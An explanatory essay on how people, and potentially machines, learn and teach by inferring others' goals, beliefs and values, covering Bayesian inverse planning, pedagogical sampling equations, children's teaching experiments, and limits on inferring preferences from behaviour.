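# Machines that learn and teach by modelling people's intentions, beliefs and values

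## What would it mean for a machine to learn and teach by understanding people?

Inferential social learning means learning from other people, and teaching them, by reasoning about the thoughts behind what they do and say. Someone who watches a neighbour rattle a door handle, swear and walk back to the car learns, without being told, that the door is locked and that the keys are probably in the car. Teaching uses similar reasoning, as when someone giving directions tells a tourist things that a local doesn't need to hear. Psychologists developed the idea to explain how humans learn, and even young children learn and teach this way. Whether machines could do the same is a newer question.

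Gweon, Fan and Kim (2023), in *Socially intelligent machines that learn from humans and help humans learn*, illustrate the idea with an example they credit to *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie's popular book on causal reasoning. A robot starts vacuuming while a man is trying to nap, and he tells it, "Don't do that again!"

If the robot takes the words as a ban on vacuuming, it never vacuums again and the house gets dirty, which the man did not want. The ban also doesn't cover the blender, so the next afternoon the robot may well make soup beside the sofa while he sleeps. Suppose instead that the robot considers why he said it and realises that he wants to sleep and the noise is stopping him. The sensible response is to stop now and finish the job when he is awake or out of the house, and the robot needs no separate instruction about the blender. The word "that" could mean vacuuming,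 vacuuming this room, or making a noise at three in the afternoon, and the robot can tell which only from the man's purpose. Gweon and colleagues call this a toy example and add that cognitive scientists do not fully understand how people interpret such commands.

### The 2023 proposal

Gweon and Fan work in psychology at Stanford, and Kim works at Google Research. Their article is an opinion piece that proposes a research direction and reports no new system or experiment.

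The proposal has three parts. First, machines that learn would infer what people intend from what they do, as the robot should have done with the nap. Second, machines that teach would work out what a person already knows and choose what to say or show accordingly, whether in a school or when a system has discovered something its users want to understand. The third part concerns the people who teach machines or learn from them. They rely on some idea of what the machine knows and how it will behave, and in 2023 the authors thought research on those ideas was "barely in its infancy". All three parts depend on each party having a working model of how the other thinks, plans and acts.

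This research aims to build machines that understand people, rather than machines that only predict what people will do or reproduce surface social behaviour such as smiling and imitation. Prediction is harder to dismiss than smiling, because a good predictor can be very useful. Pearl and Mackenzie concede this with the example of an owl, which can catch a rat by anticipating where it will run, without any idea why the rat takes that route.

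A program that learns only from records of what people did can fail when circumstances change. In their essay *AI Can’t Reason Why* (2018), Pearl and Mackenzie imagine a drugstore that hands its pricing to a machine-learning program. The store's records show no link between the price of toothpaste and the amount sold, because the previous manager changed prices only when competitors changed theirs. The program lacks this fact about the manager's reasons, so it raises the price, and customers leave. More of the same records would not have supplied the missing fact. The essay's low opinion of 2018 machines is dated, but any learner that had only the records would make the same mistake.

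Pearl and Mackenzie sort questions about causes into three levels: what tends to go with what, what will happen if someone acts, and what would have happened if things had been different. "Why did he say that?" belongs to the last level, because an answer has to support claims about situations that did not occur, such as "if he had been awake, he wouldn't have minded".

For ordinary household scenes, prediction is probably enough. A robot trained on enough recorded naps and complaints would learn to keep quiet around sleeping people without representing why. The dispute is about scenes unlike any in the training data. Pearl and Mackenzie point out that a system with only ten yes-or-no variables already raises roughly 30 million possible causal questions, so storing the answers one by one is hopeless and some compact model has to generate them. This is a good argument against a lookup table,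 but a weaker one against a neural network, which generalises from its examples and might build such a model during training. Gweon and colleagues leave open when reasoning about minds is critical and when a machine can do without it.

The authors add that machines need not copy human social learning in full. People often misunderstand each other, and in many settings human conversation may be a poor template for communication between a person and a machine. People also share concepts and habits of generalising that a machine does not have built in. The authors start from human learning because it is by far the best-known case of two complex systems exchanging a lot of information quickly.

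Even among people, coordination may depend on more than inferring the other person's state of mind. *Introduction to ‘Cognitive artificial intelligence’* (Bundy, Chater and Muggleton, 2023) summarises an alternative that Chater put forward in the same journal issue. In his account, which he calls virtual bargaining, people ask "what should we do?" and answer by simulating the agreement they would have reached if they had been able to talk beforehand. In the nap example, the robot would work out what it and the man would have agreed, which is presumably that it should vacuum while he is out. The two accounts overlap considerably, because the robot still needs to know what the man wants in order to simulate the bargain. They differ when the parties have to improvise, for example when someone invents a signal on the spot and the other has to see what it would most naturally mean.

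### Beliefs, desires, intentions and values

Everyday explanations of people's actions use a few concepts, including belief, desire and intention. A belief is something a person takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. A desire is for a state of affairs, such as being asleep. An intention is a course of action a person has decided on, such as lying on the sofa until four. People want many more things than they intend to pursue. For example, someone may want to finish a novel this afternoon but have no plan to do it.

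A value is something a person cares about across occasions, and it makes particular goals worth having. Rest, a clean home and consideration for others are values, while sleeping until four is a goal. The goal ends when the man wakes up. If a guest's baby is asleep upstairs that evening, a robot that has learned that he cares about people getting their rest will keep quiet, but one that has learned only the goal will have no reason to.

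Commonsense psychology is the everyday ability to explain and predict people's actions from their intentions, beliefs and values, and from the costs and rewards of those actions. An action's utility is its expected reward minus its expected cost to the person who takes it. The cost a person accepts is evidence of how much they value the result. For example, a man who gets up from the sofa and crosses the room to switch off a robot shows that he minds it more than a man who only grumbles.

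The core of commonsense psychology is theory of mind, meaning reasoning about mental states. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff's *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?* (1978). They called it a "theory" because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because people can predict behaviour by assuming such states. They showed a chimpanzee named Sarah videotapes of a person struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of reach, and offered her photographs, one of which showed a solution. She usually chose that photograph. Premack and Woodruff concluded that she had recognised what the person was trying to do.

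Philosophers who commented on the paper pointed out that Sarah might have picked whatever she would have done herself, or whatever usually goes with bananas. To show that someone is tracking another mind, an experimenter needs a case in which the other person's belief differs from the facts. Wimmer and Perner (1983) built one for children. A boy named Maxi puts chocolate in a cupboard and goes out, and while he is away his mother moves it to another cupboard. The child is asked where Maxi will look when he comes back. A child who points to the new cupboard has reported where the chocolate is. To choose the old cupboard, which is the right answer, the child has to keep Maxi's belief separate from their own. This is a false-belief test, a task that asks what someone will do when their belief about the world is wrong. Most three-year-olds fail it. Researchers have since put similar stories to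 language models, and they disagree about what the results mean.

False beliefs matter outside the laboratory too. Suppose the man tells the robot to clean the kitchen because he thinks it is still dirty. If the robot keeps track of what he believes, it will tell him the kitchen is done instead of following his words and cleaning it again.

### From an action back to a mind

Several states of mind could produce the same words, so a learner has to weigh explanations against each other. Bayes' rule is the standard way to do it. In words: confidence in an explanation after seeing some evidence equals confidence in it beforehand, multiplied by how probable the evidence is under that explanation and divided by how probable the evidence is overall. In one line, with *h* for the hypothesis and *e* for the evidence:

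P(*h* | *e*) = P(*h*) × P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e*)

In an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, about one in 700 forty-year-old women has breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 73 percent of the women who have it and 12 percent of those who don't, so 12.1 percent of all women test positive. Dividing 73 by 12.1 gives about 6, so a positive result multiplies the starting probability by six, from 1 in 700 to about 1 in 116, which is still below one percent. People tend to forget the starting probability, but it matters as much as the evidence.

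The robot can treat the complaint in the same way. The numbers here are invented, but the steps are general. The robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the man dislikes vacuuming in general or that he only dislikes being woken by it. If he disliked vacuuming in general, he would complain about half the time he heard it. If he only minded being woken, he would complain at every nap and never otherwise. The complaint alone therefore favours the nap explanation by just 2 to 1. But the robot has also vacuumed four times while he was awake, and he said nothing. Four silences in a row are certain under the nap explanation but have a probability of one in 16 if he dislikes vacuuming in general, so they favour the nap explanation by 16 to 1. Combined with the complaint, they raise the odds to 32 to 1, and the chance that he wants no more vacuuming at all falls to about 3 percent.

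Researchers call this kind of calculation inverse planning, which means inferring a person's goals and beliefs by asking which of them would have made the observed actions sensible. A robot that uses it can only choose among the explanations it starts with. If "quiet while people sleep" is not one of them, no number of complaints will add it. This is one reason Gweon and colleagues worry about machines that lack human concepts.

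### Who counts as a teacher

In this line of research, a teacher is anyone whose actions or words a learner can learn from, even if that person doesn't mean to teach. Gweon and colleagues give the example of someone who presses a button to start a toy. If an onlooker learns from this what the button does, the person who pressed it was a teacher. Learning is especially powerful when both sides cooperate, with the teacher choosing what to show and the learner taking that choice into account, but the definition doesn't require cooperation.

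The broad definition includes the people who supply data to AI systems. Gweon and colleagues give the example of labelling a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge with San Francisco behind it. Someone who recognises the place may write "Golden Gate Bridge" or "San Francisco", while someone who doesn't may write "bridge" or "city". The same person might also choose different labels for a child and for a tourist. A label is therefore evidence about both the picture and the person who wrote it. A learner that ignores the person may treat "bridge" and "Golden Gate Bridge" as if only one could be correct.

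Labellers for the influential image collections received very brief instructions and little explanation of what the labels were for. As a result, the labels are consistent, which is useful for training, but they contain little of the variation in purpose that could help a machine learn how purposes shape what people say. Gweon and colleagues would like datasets that keep that variation, including demonstrations of housework that differ depending on whether the cleaner is a professional or a novice and whether a human or a robot is watching.

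A language model has far more teachers. It is a neural network that learns to predict text, most of which people put on the internet for others to read. The writers had purposes and audiences in mind, but the training procedure makes no explicit use of either. It rewards the network for predicting what comes next. A model may still learn something about the writers' purposes, since these help to predict their words. In 2023, Gweon and colleagues noted that models could already explain photosynthesis differently when told that the reader was seven years old, but they did not think this settled whether such a model has a causal understanding of other minds.

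Developers then usually adjust the model to follow instructions, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, raters rank several answers to the same prompt. Developers use the rankings to train a second model to give higher scores to the answers that raters prefer. They then adjust the language model to produce answers that score higher.

The rater in this procedure is both a learner, who reads an answer and judges it, and a teacher, whose judgement changes the model. But the procedure, as Gweon and colleagues described it in 2023, treats the judgement as a simple reward signal. People usually mean something by the feedback they give each other. A tutor may mark down a correct essay to get a capable student to try something harder, but would have praised the same essay from a beginner. The score alone doesn't convey the tutor's reason. Gweon and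 colleagues suggest that a machine that modelled raters' reasons for their choices could learn more from a few answers picked out as the best and worst than from a long series of rankings, and could give more weight to raters whose standards had proved reliable.

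## How do people learn and teach by reasoning about each other's minds?

In *Inferential social learning* (2021), Gweon treats both learning and teaching as probabilistic inference. Helpful people select what they show, and a learner who knows this can infer more from a demonstration than it directly shows. Accounts of social learning often describe it as passively copying other people and trusting what they say, which Gweon argues leaves out much of what makes human learning powerful.

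Young children imitate a great deal and believe most of what they hear, but Gweon and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that they do so selectively, depending on who is doing what and why. The theory attributes this selectivity to inference, while its main rival attributes it to a set of rules about whom to copy.

### Costs and rewards

In *The Naïve Utility Calculus*, Jara-Ettinger, Gweon and colleagues (2016) propose that, from early infancy, people's commonsense psychology rests on one assumption, that others choose the action with the highest utility (expected reward minus cost). An observer who assumes this can predict what someone will do, or use inverse planning to infer the costs and rewards behind a choice.

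In one experiment, five-year-olds watched a puppet choose crackers over cookies when both were equally far away, and cookies over crackers when the cookies were closer. Although the puppet had chosen each snack once, the children said that it preferred crackers. This is right if walking takes effort, because only the first choice was a fair comparison.

Children can also infer how hard an action is for someone when they know what that person wants. In one experiment, two puppets could choose between cookies on a low box and crackers on a high one. Both took the cookies, and neither tried to climb. The children knew that one puppet preferred crackers and that the other liked both equally. When the experimenter asked which puppet couldn't climb, they picked the one that preferred crackers, because only that puppet had a reason to climb.

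Similar reasoning affects whom children like. Two-year-olds watched one puppet start a musical toy on the first try and another succeed only after several. When both puppets then refused to help a parent with the toy, the toddlers judged the one that had struggled to be nicer, presumably because helping would have taken it more effort.

People act on the rewards they expect, which may differ from the rewards they get. In one experiment, four-year-olds watched two puppets each choose a rambutan over an African cucumber, and then one puppet said "yuck". When asked which puppet had never seen these fruits before, the children picked the one that disliked its choice. Working out who is ignorant in this way can help people decide whom to learn from.

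The proposal concerns what people assume about each other. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues acknowledge that utility theory fails in many economic settings as a scientific account of how people decide. They compare the assumption to everyday intuitions about physics, which are oversimplified but good enough for catching a ball. The assumption also leaves some cases ambiguous. A woman who walks five miles to a bakery may love the bread or may love walking. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suppose that observers treat the action as the cost and the outcome as the reward by default.

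The evidence is weaker for infants than for five-year-olds. Babies look longer when a character keeps hopping after the barrier in its way has gone. They may expect the character to save effort, or they may only expect it to take the shortest path. According to a 2016 paper, nobody had run the experiments that would distinguish path length from time and energy.

### What a teacher leaves out

Someone who knows a toy well and shows how it works would normally show everything interesting about it, so a learner can draw a conclusion from what the teacher doesn't show. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested whether preschoolers do this. They built a toy from coloured plastic pipes with four hard-to-spot functions: one tube squeaked when pulled, another lit up at the press of a hidden button, a pad played notes, and a pair of tubes hid a mirror.

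The 85 children were between four and six years old. For one group, the experimenter announced that she would show how her toy worked, then pulled the squeaking tube twice. A second group saw the same lesson, but immediately afterwards she said she had forgotten to write something down and had to go and do so. For a third group, she acted as if she had just found the toy and made it squeak by accident. The fourth group saw no demonstration. She then left each child to play and "figure out how this toy works".

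| What the child saw | Children | Playing time | Kinds of action tried | Share of time on the squeaker | Other functions found (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete lesson | 25 | 119 s | 4.0 | 68% | 0.72 |
| Interrupted lesson | 20 | 180 s | 5.3 | 53% | 1.30 |
| Accidental squeak | 20 | 133 s | 5.9 | 38% | 1.20 |
| No demonstration | 20 | 206 s | 6.2 | – | 1.15 |

Children who had a complete lesson tried fewer things and found fewer of the other functions. The statistical tests compared them with the other groups combined, so they do not establish a difference from each group separately. Playing time is the least reliable measure, since the accident group played only 13 seconds longer than the complete-lesson group. The difference in what the children tried is more reliable because it also appeared in the first minute of play, when children who had the complete lesson tried 3.2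 kinds of action and the other groups tried between 3.8 and 4.9. They therefore did not try fewer things only because they stopped sooner.

The most useful comparison is the interrupted lesson, in which children heard the same announcement and saw the same two pulls but had reason to think the experimenter might have gone on to show more.

The taught children's inference was sensible but wrong, because the experimenter had deliberately withheld three functions. Bonawitz and colleagues see a trade-off in which children learn the lesson efficiently but become less likely to discover anything beyond it. This trade-off is worthwhile when the teacher knows the subject thoroughly, but not when she knows only part of it. They suggest that letting children investigate before the lesson might sometimes be enough to avoid this drawback.

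### The equations

How much a learner should infer from examples depends on how they were chosen. Suppose someone picks objects in a room at random and says whether each is a "cat". A newcomer to the language learns only whether the word applies to those objects. If the speaker instead picks at random among the cats, the newcomer should favour narrow meanings, since three cats in a row would be an unlikely coincidence if the word meant "animal". A teacher picks examples to lead the learner to the right concept, which is called pedagogical sampling.

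Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, expressed this in two equations. Write T(*d* | *h*) for the probability that the teacher shows demonstration *d* when hypothesis *h* is true, and L(*h* | *d*) for the learner's confidence in *h* after seeing *d*. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The teacher's choice is then

T(*d* | *h*) ∝ L(*h* | *d*)^α

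and the learner's inference is Bayes' rule with that teacher in it:

L(*h* | *d*) = T(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*) / Σ T(*d* | *h′*) × P(*h′*)

where P(*h*) is the learner's confidence beforehand and the sum runs over every hypothesis *h′* that the learner considers. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful demonstrations. At zero she shows anything true, at random. At very high values she shows only the best demonstration, which is risky if she has misjudged what the learner thinks. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1 throughout, so that she picks demonstrations in direct proportion to how much belief in the truth each would produce.

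Each equation contains the other, so researchers usually start with a learner who assumes that nobody chose the demonstration. They compute the teacher's choices for this learner, use those choices to compute a better-informed learner, and repeat both steps until the numbers stop changing.

For example, a learner sees one function of a toy that is equally likely to have one function or two. If the demonstration was an accident, the learner would always see just one function from a one-function toy, and would see just one from a two-function toy half the time. The learner's probability that the toy has only one function is therefore 1/(1 + ½) = 2/3.

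Suppose a teacher knows that the toy has two functions and expects to face this learner. If she shows one function, the learner will give a probability of 1/3 to the toy having two. If she shows both, the learner will be certain. She chooses between the two options in proportion to these probabilities, 1/3 to 1, so she shows only one function a quarter of the time. A learner who expects such a teacher and sees one function has odds of 1 to ¼ in favour of the toy having only one, which is a probability of 4/5.

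A teacher who expects that learner compares 1/5 with 1, so she stops after one function of a two-function toy only a sixth of the time. When the learner sees just one function, the probability he gives to there being no other therefore rises to 6/7. Further rounds of this reasoning raise it to 8/9, 10/11 and so on. In the limit, the teacher always shows both functions, and a learner who sees just one is certain that there is no other.

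The equations describe the result of the reasoning. Shafto and colleagues do not claim that anyone goes through these rounds mentally, and a simpler psychological process might produce the same result. The equations can have more than one solution, and the starting assumption determines which one the calculation reaches.

They tested the model with a game in which eighteen adult students saw a rectangle on a screen and chose two points to help a learner work out where it was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside the rectangle. The model predicts that people will choose inside points at opposite corners and outside points close to the edge. After a correction for the size of each region, 87 percent of the inside points were in the corners and 97 percent of the outside points were in the band nearest the rectangle, whereas random choices would have been spread evenly across the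 regions.

Other students had to guess the rectangle. When they believed that a teacher had chosen two points inside it, they drew rectangles with those points near the corners. Students without a teacher did not, but they had picked their own points to ask about, so the two groups differed in the examples they saw as well as in their reasons to trust them. Teachers could also follow an easy rule like "mark the corners" without thinking about a learner.

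Children's behaviour when they overhear a lesson is harder to explain by a rule of thumb. In the equations, the teacher's choice depends on what the learner already believes. A child who overhears a lesson meant for another child, who presumably knows as little as she does, can treat it as a lesson to herself. But if the lesson is meant for an adult, the teacher may have skipped things the adult already knew or wouldn't care about.

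In a second experiment, Bonawitz and colleagues tested 64 preschoolers with the same pipe toy. The experimenter either taught the child directly, taught another child or the child's own parent two metres away, or made the toy squeak for her own amusement. Children taught directly tried 3.1 kinds of action on average, and those who overheard a lesson to another child were fairly close, at 3.9. Children tried 5.3 kinds after a lesson to their parent and 5.1 after the experimenter amused herself.

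These results count against the simpler account that eye contact and direct address make a child treat a demonstration as a lesson. Children who received these signals still explored when the lesson was interrupted, and children who overheard a lesson addressed to someone else still held back from exploring. Bonawitz and colleagues could not rule out that the children paid more attention to an unfamiliar child than to their own parent, but they think this is unlikely because both groups learned the squeak equally well.

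### Judging a teacher and choosing what to show

If children expect teachers to show everything important, they should think less of a teacher who doesn't. Gweon, Pelton and colleagues (2014), in *Sins of omission*, had six- and seven-year-olds watch a puppet demonstrate one function of a toy to a learner who knew nothing about it. For some children the toy had only that function, and for others it had three more. The demonstration was the same, but children rated the puppet lower when it had left functions out. When a teacher who had left functions out then showed them a new toy, children explored it more, to make up for what the teacher might have omitted.

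Younger children find it harder to tell when a teacher leaves something out. Gweon and Asaba (2018), in *Order Matters*, found that 28 six- and seven-year-olds distinguished fully informative teachers from those who omitted information, whichever they saw first. The 82 four- and five-year-olds did so only if they had seen the fully informative teacher first. Children this young may need to see a complete lesson before they can notice that something is missing from another.

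Teaching well also means leaving out what the learner doesn't need. Gweon, Shafto and Schulz studied this in children aged four to seven (*Development of Children’s Sensitivity to Overinformativeness in Learning and Teaching*, 2018). One task used a toy with 20 buttons, of which only three played music. According to a 2023 summary by Gweon and colleagues, children pressed all 20 buttons for a learner who knew nothing about the toy. When the learner already knew that only a few buttons worked, but not which ones, the children pressed only the three that played music.

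Pressing the 17 dead buttons is useful because a newcomer who sees only three buttons play music will probably suppose that all the others do too. With the pipe toy, children supposed that the parts nobody had shown them did nothing. The inferences differ because learners expect identical buttons on one toy to do similar things, but expect most bits of plastic pipe to do nothing. A teacher has to know what the learner expects before she can tell whether it is safe to leave something out.

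Children apply the same standard to other teachers. In an experiment with 184 participants, five- to seven-year-olds saw teachers demonstrate a toy. If the learner was new to the toy, they preferred the teacher who gave a long, exhaustive demonstration, but if the learner already knew about it, they preferred the one who gave a short, selective demonstration. The sample also included four-year-olds, but Gweon, Shafto and Schulz conclude only that children understand the trade-off by the age of five.

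The effort required of both teacher and learner also matters. In *To give a fish or to teach how to fish*, Gweon, Chu and Schulz gave children a toy whose workings were ambiguous. The children worked to clear up the ambiguity only when the learner wanted to know how the toy worked. Gweon and colleagues report that in a study by Bridgers and colleagues (2020), children chose to teach a toy that would be hard for the learner to work out alone over one that would be easy to discover. This choice is sensible because the utility of a lesson is roughly the effort it saves the learner.

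### When is it worth thinking about another mind?

People can also learn from others with less mental effort, using rules that don't require them to work out what the other person was trying to do. They can copy the majority or whoever is doing well, or trust whoever sounds confident. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Using Theory of Mind to Arbitrate between Social and Non-social Learning*, acknowledge that such rules have captured regularities in animal behaviour and across human cultures. In a more refined version, learners track how reliable each source has been and give more weight to the better ones.

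Copying other people can fail because they often want something else. A queue outside a famous Italian restaurant is poor guidance for someone who wants noodles. Vélez and Gweon argued in *Learning from other minds* (2021) that models of social learning therefore need to represent how hidden mental states lead to visible actions. But watching people and working out their goals takes time and effort, so a sensible learner would do it only when the benefit outweighs the effort.

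Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, built a model of that decision and tested it with a treasure hunt. A player has to reach a particular chest, which may be behind a coloured barrier. To pass the barrier, the player needs an amulet, which only one of several wizards of that colour has. Another character knows which wizard has it but may be heading for a different chest. At each turn the player can move, or stay put and watch the other character take one step. In the 2026 version of the game, the player lost 3 points for moving, 5 for questioning a wizard and 1 for watching.

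The model compares the cost of searching alone with the expected cost of watching first. For each guess *i* about where the other character is going and what it knows, the model takes the guess's probability *p*, the number of steps *T* that the player would need to watch, and the cost *C* of the search that would remain afterwards. With *c* for the price of watching one step, the expected cost is

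Σ *pᵢ* × (*c* × *Tᵢ* + *Cᵢ*)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player would lose 30 points by searching alone. If the other character wants an amulet, watching it for four steps will cut the remaining search to 20 points, for a total loss of 24. If it is heading for an open chest, the player will waste three steps finding that out and still lose 30 points searching, for a total of 33. When both are equally likely, the average loss from watching is 28.5 points, slightly less than from searching alone. If the chance that the character wants an amulet falls to one in five, the average loss from watching rises to 31.2, and the player should search alone instead. The model updates these probabilities by inverse planning after every step it observes.

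Ying and colleagues recruited 222 people for the 2025 study. The model's predictions of how long players would watch correlated with their behaviour at 0.83. The behaviour of one half of the players correlated with that of the other half at 0.8, so the model had little room for improvement. Small changes to a map had the expected effects. On one map, players watched for about three steps, until the other character's turn revealed the right wizard. With two more wizards on the map, the same path was less revealing, and players watched for seven steps.

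The 2026 study extended this to four experiments with 321 recruits. The model's agreement with people was 0.89, where 1 is an exact match. Ying and colleagues also tested versions of the model without reasoning about goals and beliefs, without comparing costs, or without both, and none scored above 0.21. They fixed the model's settings in advance rather than adjusting them to fit the players.

The last experiment is the best evidence against a fixed rule such as "watch the expert". One character, the expert, knew which wizard had the amulet, and the other, a novice, had to try wizards until it found the right one. When the map had few wizards and the novice stood next to one, people preferred to watch the novice, because its next move would show whether that wizard had the amulet. When the map had many wizards, seeing the novice try one ruled out only a small fraction of the possibilities,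 and people switched to watching the expert.

This answers the objection only in part. The model penalises players for time spent watching but not for thinking, so it shows that people weigh watching someone against exploring alone. Neither study tested whether people also weigh reasoning about minds against a copying rule that takes less thought, and fall back on the rule when reasoning isn't worth the effort. The rival models in both studies were simplified versions of the main model, and with only one or two other characters on the map, there was no majority to copy.

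People also watched more than was optimal under the model in all four of the 2026 experiments. They may have been guarding against their own misreadings, or they may have been curious. The characters in the game pursued their own goals and never tried to help. A helpful character might have taken a longer path to make the right wizard obvious, and a player who recognised the detour as a hint could have stopped watching sooner. The teaching equations describe this kind of cooperation, but the model does not yet include it.

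## How does inferring goals and beliefs differ from predicting or imitating behaviour?

A woman walks past the near cupboard in her kitchen, opens the far one and takes out the tea. A machine that watches her could learn to imitate her by walking to the far cupboard when it is in this kitchen. Machine-learning researchers call this behavioural cloning, and they usually train a network on pairs of situations and actions until it gives the recorded action for each situation. The machine could instead learn to predict what she will do, so that tomorrow it expects her at the far cupboard and keeps out of her way. Or it could infer her goal, which is to get tea, and her belief that the tea is in the far cupboard.

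Imitation and prediction are easy to confuse because a machine can learn either from the same recordings. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) points out that a machine can predict an action without being able to perform it, and may have information that the person it observes lacks. If a woman opens the wrong drawer every morning before she finds the spoons, a machine that imitates her will open the wrong drawer too. A machine that is good at prediction will predict this, but only one that has inferred what she is looking for can treat it as a mistake.

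*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) lists three cases in which inferring a person's goals is worth the extra effort: when the machine has to do better than the person, when it has to work somewhere new, and when people need to understand what it has learned. A goal is also usually much shorter to write down than a list of what to do in every situation.

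### The formula, with tea and coffee

Inverse planning starts with a guess about how people choose, and then works backwards. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand each other's actions. The backward step is Bayes' rule:

P(*goal, belief* | *action*) ∝ P(*action* | *goal, belief*) × P(*goal, belief*)

The forward step says how likely a person with that goal and belief would be to take the action:

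P(*action* | *goal, belief*) ∝ exp(β × U)

Here U is the utility the person expects from the action, and exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. The parameter β controls how reliably people pick their best option. When β is zero they choose at random, and when it is very high they almost always pick the best option.

Suppose the far cupboard holds tea and takes 3 units of effort to reach, while the near one holds coffee and takes 1. The drink the woman wants is worth 5 units of effort to her, the other drink is worth nothing, and β is 1. She may know which cupboard holds which drink, or she may have the two mixed up.

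| What she wants and believes | Utility she expects from the far cupboard | Utility she expects from the near cupboard | Chance that she walks to the far one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants tea, knows the places | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 95.3% |
| Wants coffee, knows the places | 0 − 3 = −3 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0.09% |
| Wants tea, has them swapped | 0 − 3 = −3 | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0.09% |
| Wants coffee, has them swapped | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 95.3% |

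If she is equally likely beforehand to want tea or coffee, and we are certain she knows where each is kept, the probability that she wants tea is about 99.9 percent after she walks to the far cupboard (95.3 / (95.3 + 0.09)). If there is instead a 10 percent chance that she has the two locations mixed up, she would walk to the far cupboard 85.7 percent of the time if she wanted tea and 9.6 percent of the time if she wanted coffee. The probability that she wants tea then falls to about 90 percent.

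Nearly all of the other 10 percent goes to the explanation that she wants coffee but has misremembered where it is. If she opens the far cupboard, sees the tea, shuts the door and walks back to the near one, that explanation becomes the most likely. A single walk is therefore evidence about her wants and beliefs together, and an observer who ignores her beliefs will be too sure about her wants.

Now someone moves the tea to the near cupboard and the coffee to the far one, and tells her. The copy still goes to the far cupboard. The goal model predicts she will go to the near one, with about 90 percent probability if it allowed for a mistake on the first walk and 99.8 percent if it didn't.

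The copy fails because the tea never moved in the recordings, so "go to the far cupboard" and "go to the tea" fitted them equally well. A network trained on a year of recordings in which the tea moved around might well have learned to follow it. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says that imitation needs a lot of data and often fails outside the places where it learned, while inverse planning needs little data but takes a lot of computing and requires someone to list the possible goals in advance.

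### Do people reason this way?

The main test is by Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. They showed people animations of a hungry student on a campus with only two parking spots for three food trucks: Korean, Lebanese and Mexican. From his office the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

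Most observers conclude that he wanted Mexican food and thought the Mexican truck might be round the corner. That truck isn't in the scene, so nobody could identify it as his goal using a rule of the form "people want what they walk towards".

The model extends the kitchen formula with steps for seeing and for changing one's mind. Write *S* for the situation, *V* for what the student can see from where he stands, *D* for his desires, *B₀* and *B₁* for his beliefs before and after looking, and *A* for what he does. Then

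P(*B₀, B₁, D, V, S* | *A*) ∝ P(*A* | *B₁, D*) × P(*B₁* | *V, B₀*) × P(*V* | *S*) × P(*B₀, D, S*)

From right to left, the factors are what the observer thought beforehand, what the student sees, what the student believes after seeing it, and what he then does. The full model repeats this for every step of the walk.

Sixteen people rated the student's desires and his initial beliefs in 73 versions of the scene. In another experiment, the participants knew which food the person preferred and had to work out from his path where the carts were. Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with their model and three rivals. The numbers are correlations with people's average answers.

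| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Where the hidden carts are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full inverse planning | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Assumes that the person already knows where everything is | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Ignores the effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Uses cues from movement, with no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The movement model is the most serious rival to inverse planning. It turns cues such as "he moved towards the far spot" directly into ratings, and it did as well as inverse planning on beliefs. But Baker and colleagues had to fit it separately to each experiment, with 10 adjustable weights in the first and 48 in the second, and even with 48 it did poorly on the hidden carts. The full model had only one parameter, β, to fit to people's answers.

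The 0.91 for desires is easy to overinterpret. It comes from differences between seven broad types of scene, and within a type the model's finer predictions had almost no relation to what people said. The researchers also left out five scenes in which the student's path made no sense for a rational person. Finally, the score measures agreement with human observers, which is the right standard for a theory of how people understand each other but doesn't show that the inferences would be true of a real student.

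Baker and colleagues could list every possible arrangement of trucks, but nobody can do that for the objects in an ordinary home. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) kept the formula but used a language model to estimate how likely each action would be, given a goal and a belief. This method correctly answered 81.3 percent of questions about videos of someone searching a simulated apartment for household objects, compared with 93.0 percent for people.

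### Many minds fit the same behaviour

The kitchen calculation assumed that the woman tends to choose what is best for her. Every probability in the table would be the same if she tended to choose what is worst for her (β = −1) and had the opposite tastes, hating tea and enjoying walking, because the two minus signs cancel.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove more generally that, for any behaviour and any goal, some way of planning leads from that goal to that behaviour. The woman may want tea and plan sensibly, she may want nothing and act out of habit, or she may want, at each moment, to do exactly what she is doing.

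More observation doesn't help, because their proof already assumes an observer who can perfectly predict what the person would do in every situation. If the tea is moved to the near cupboard, the woman who hates tea and plans badly will go there, just like the woman who loves it.

Picking the wrong explanation of a person's behaviour does no harm if the machine only has to stay out of her way, but it matters if the machine has to help her, because one explanation implies that it should fetch the tea and the other that it should hide it. If the machine assumes nothing about how she plans, then whatever it does, there is some goal it can't rule out under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible. I find this the clearest reason to distinguish prediction from goal inference, because her goal is still unknown even though the prediction is perfect.

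Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't work either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the explanation. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, so the tea hater explanation is about as simple as the tea lover one. The explanation that the woman wants nothing and acts from habit is among the simplest of all.

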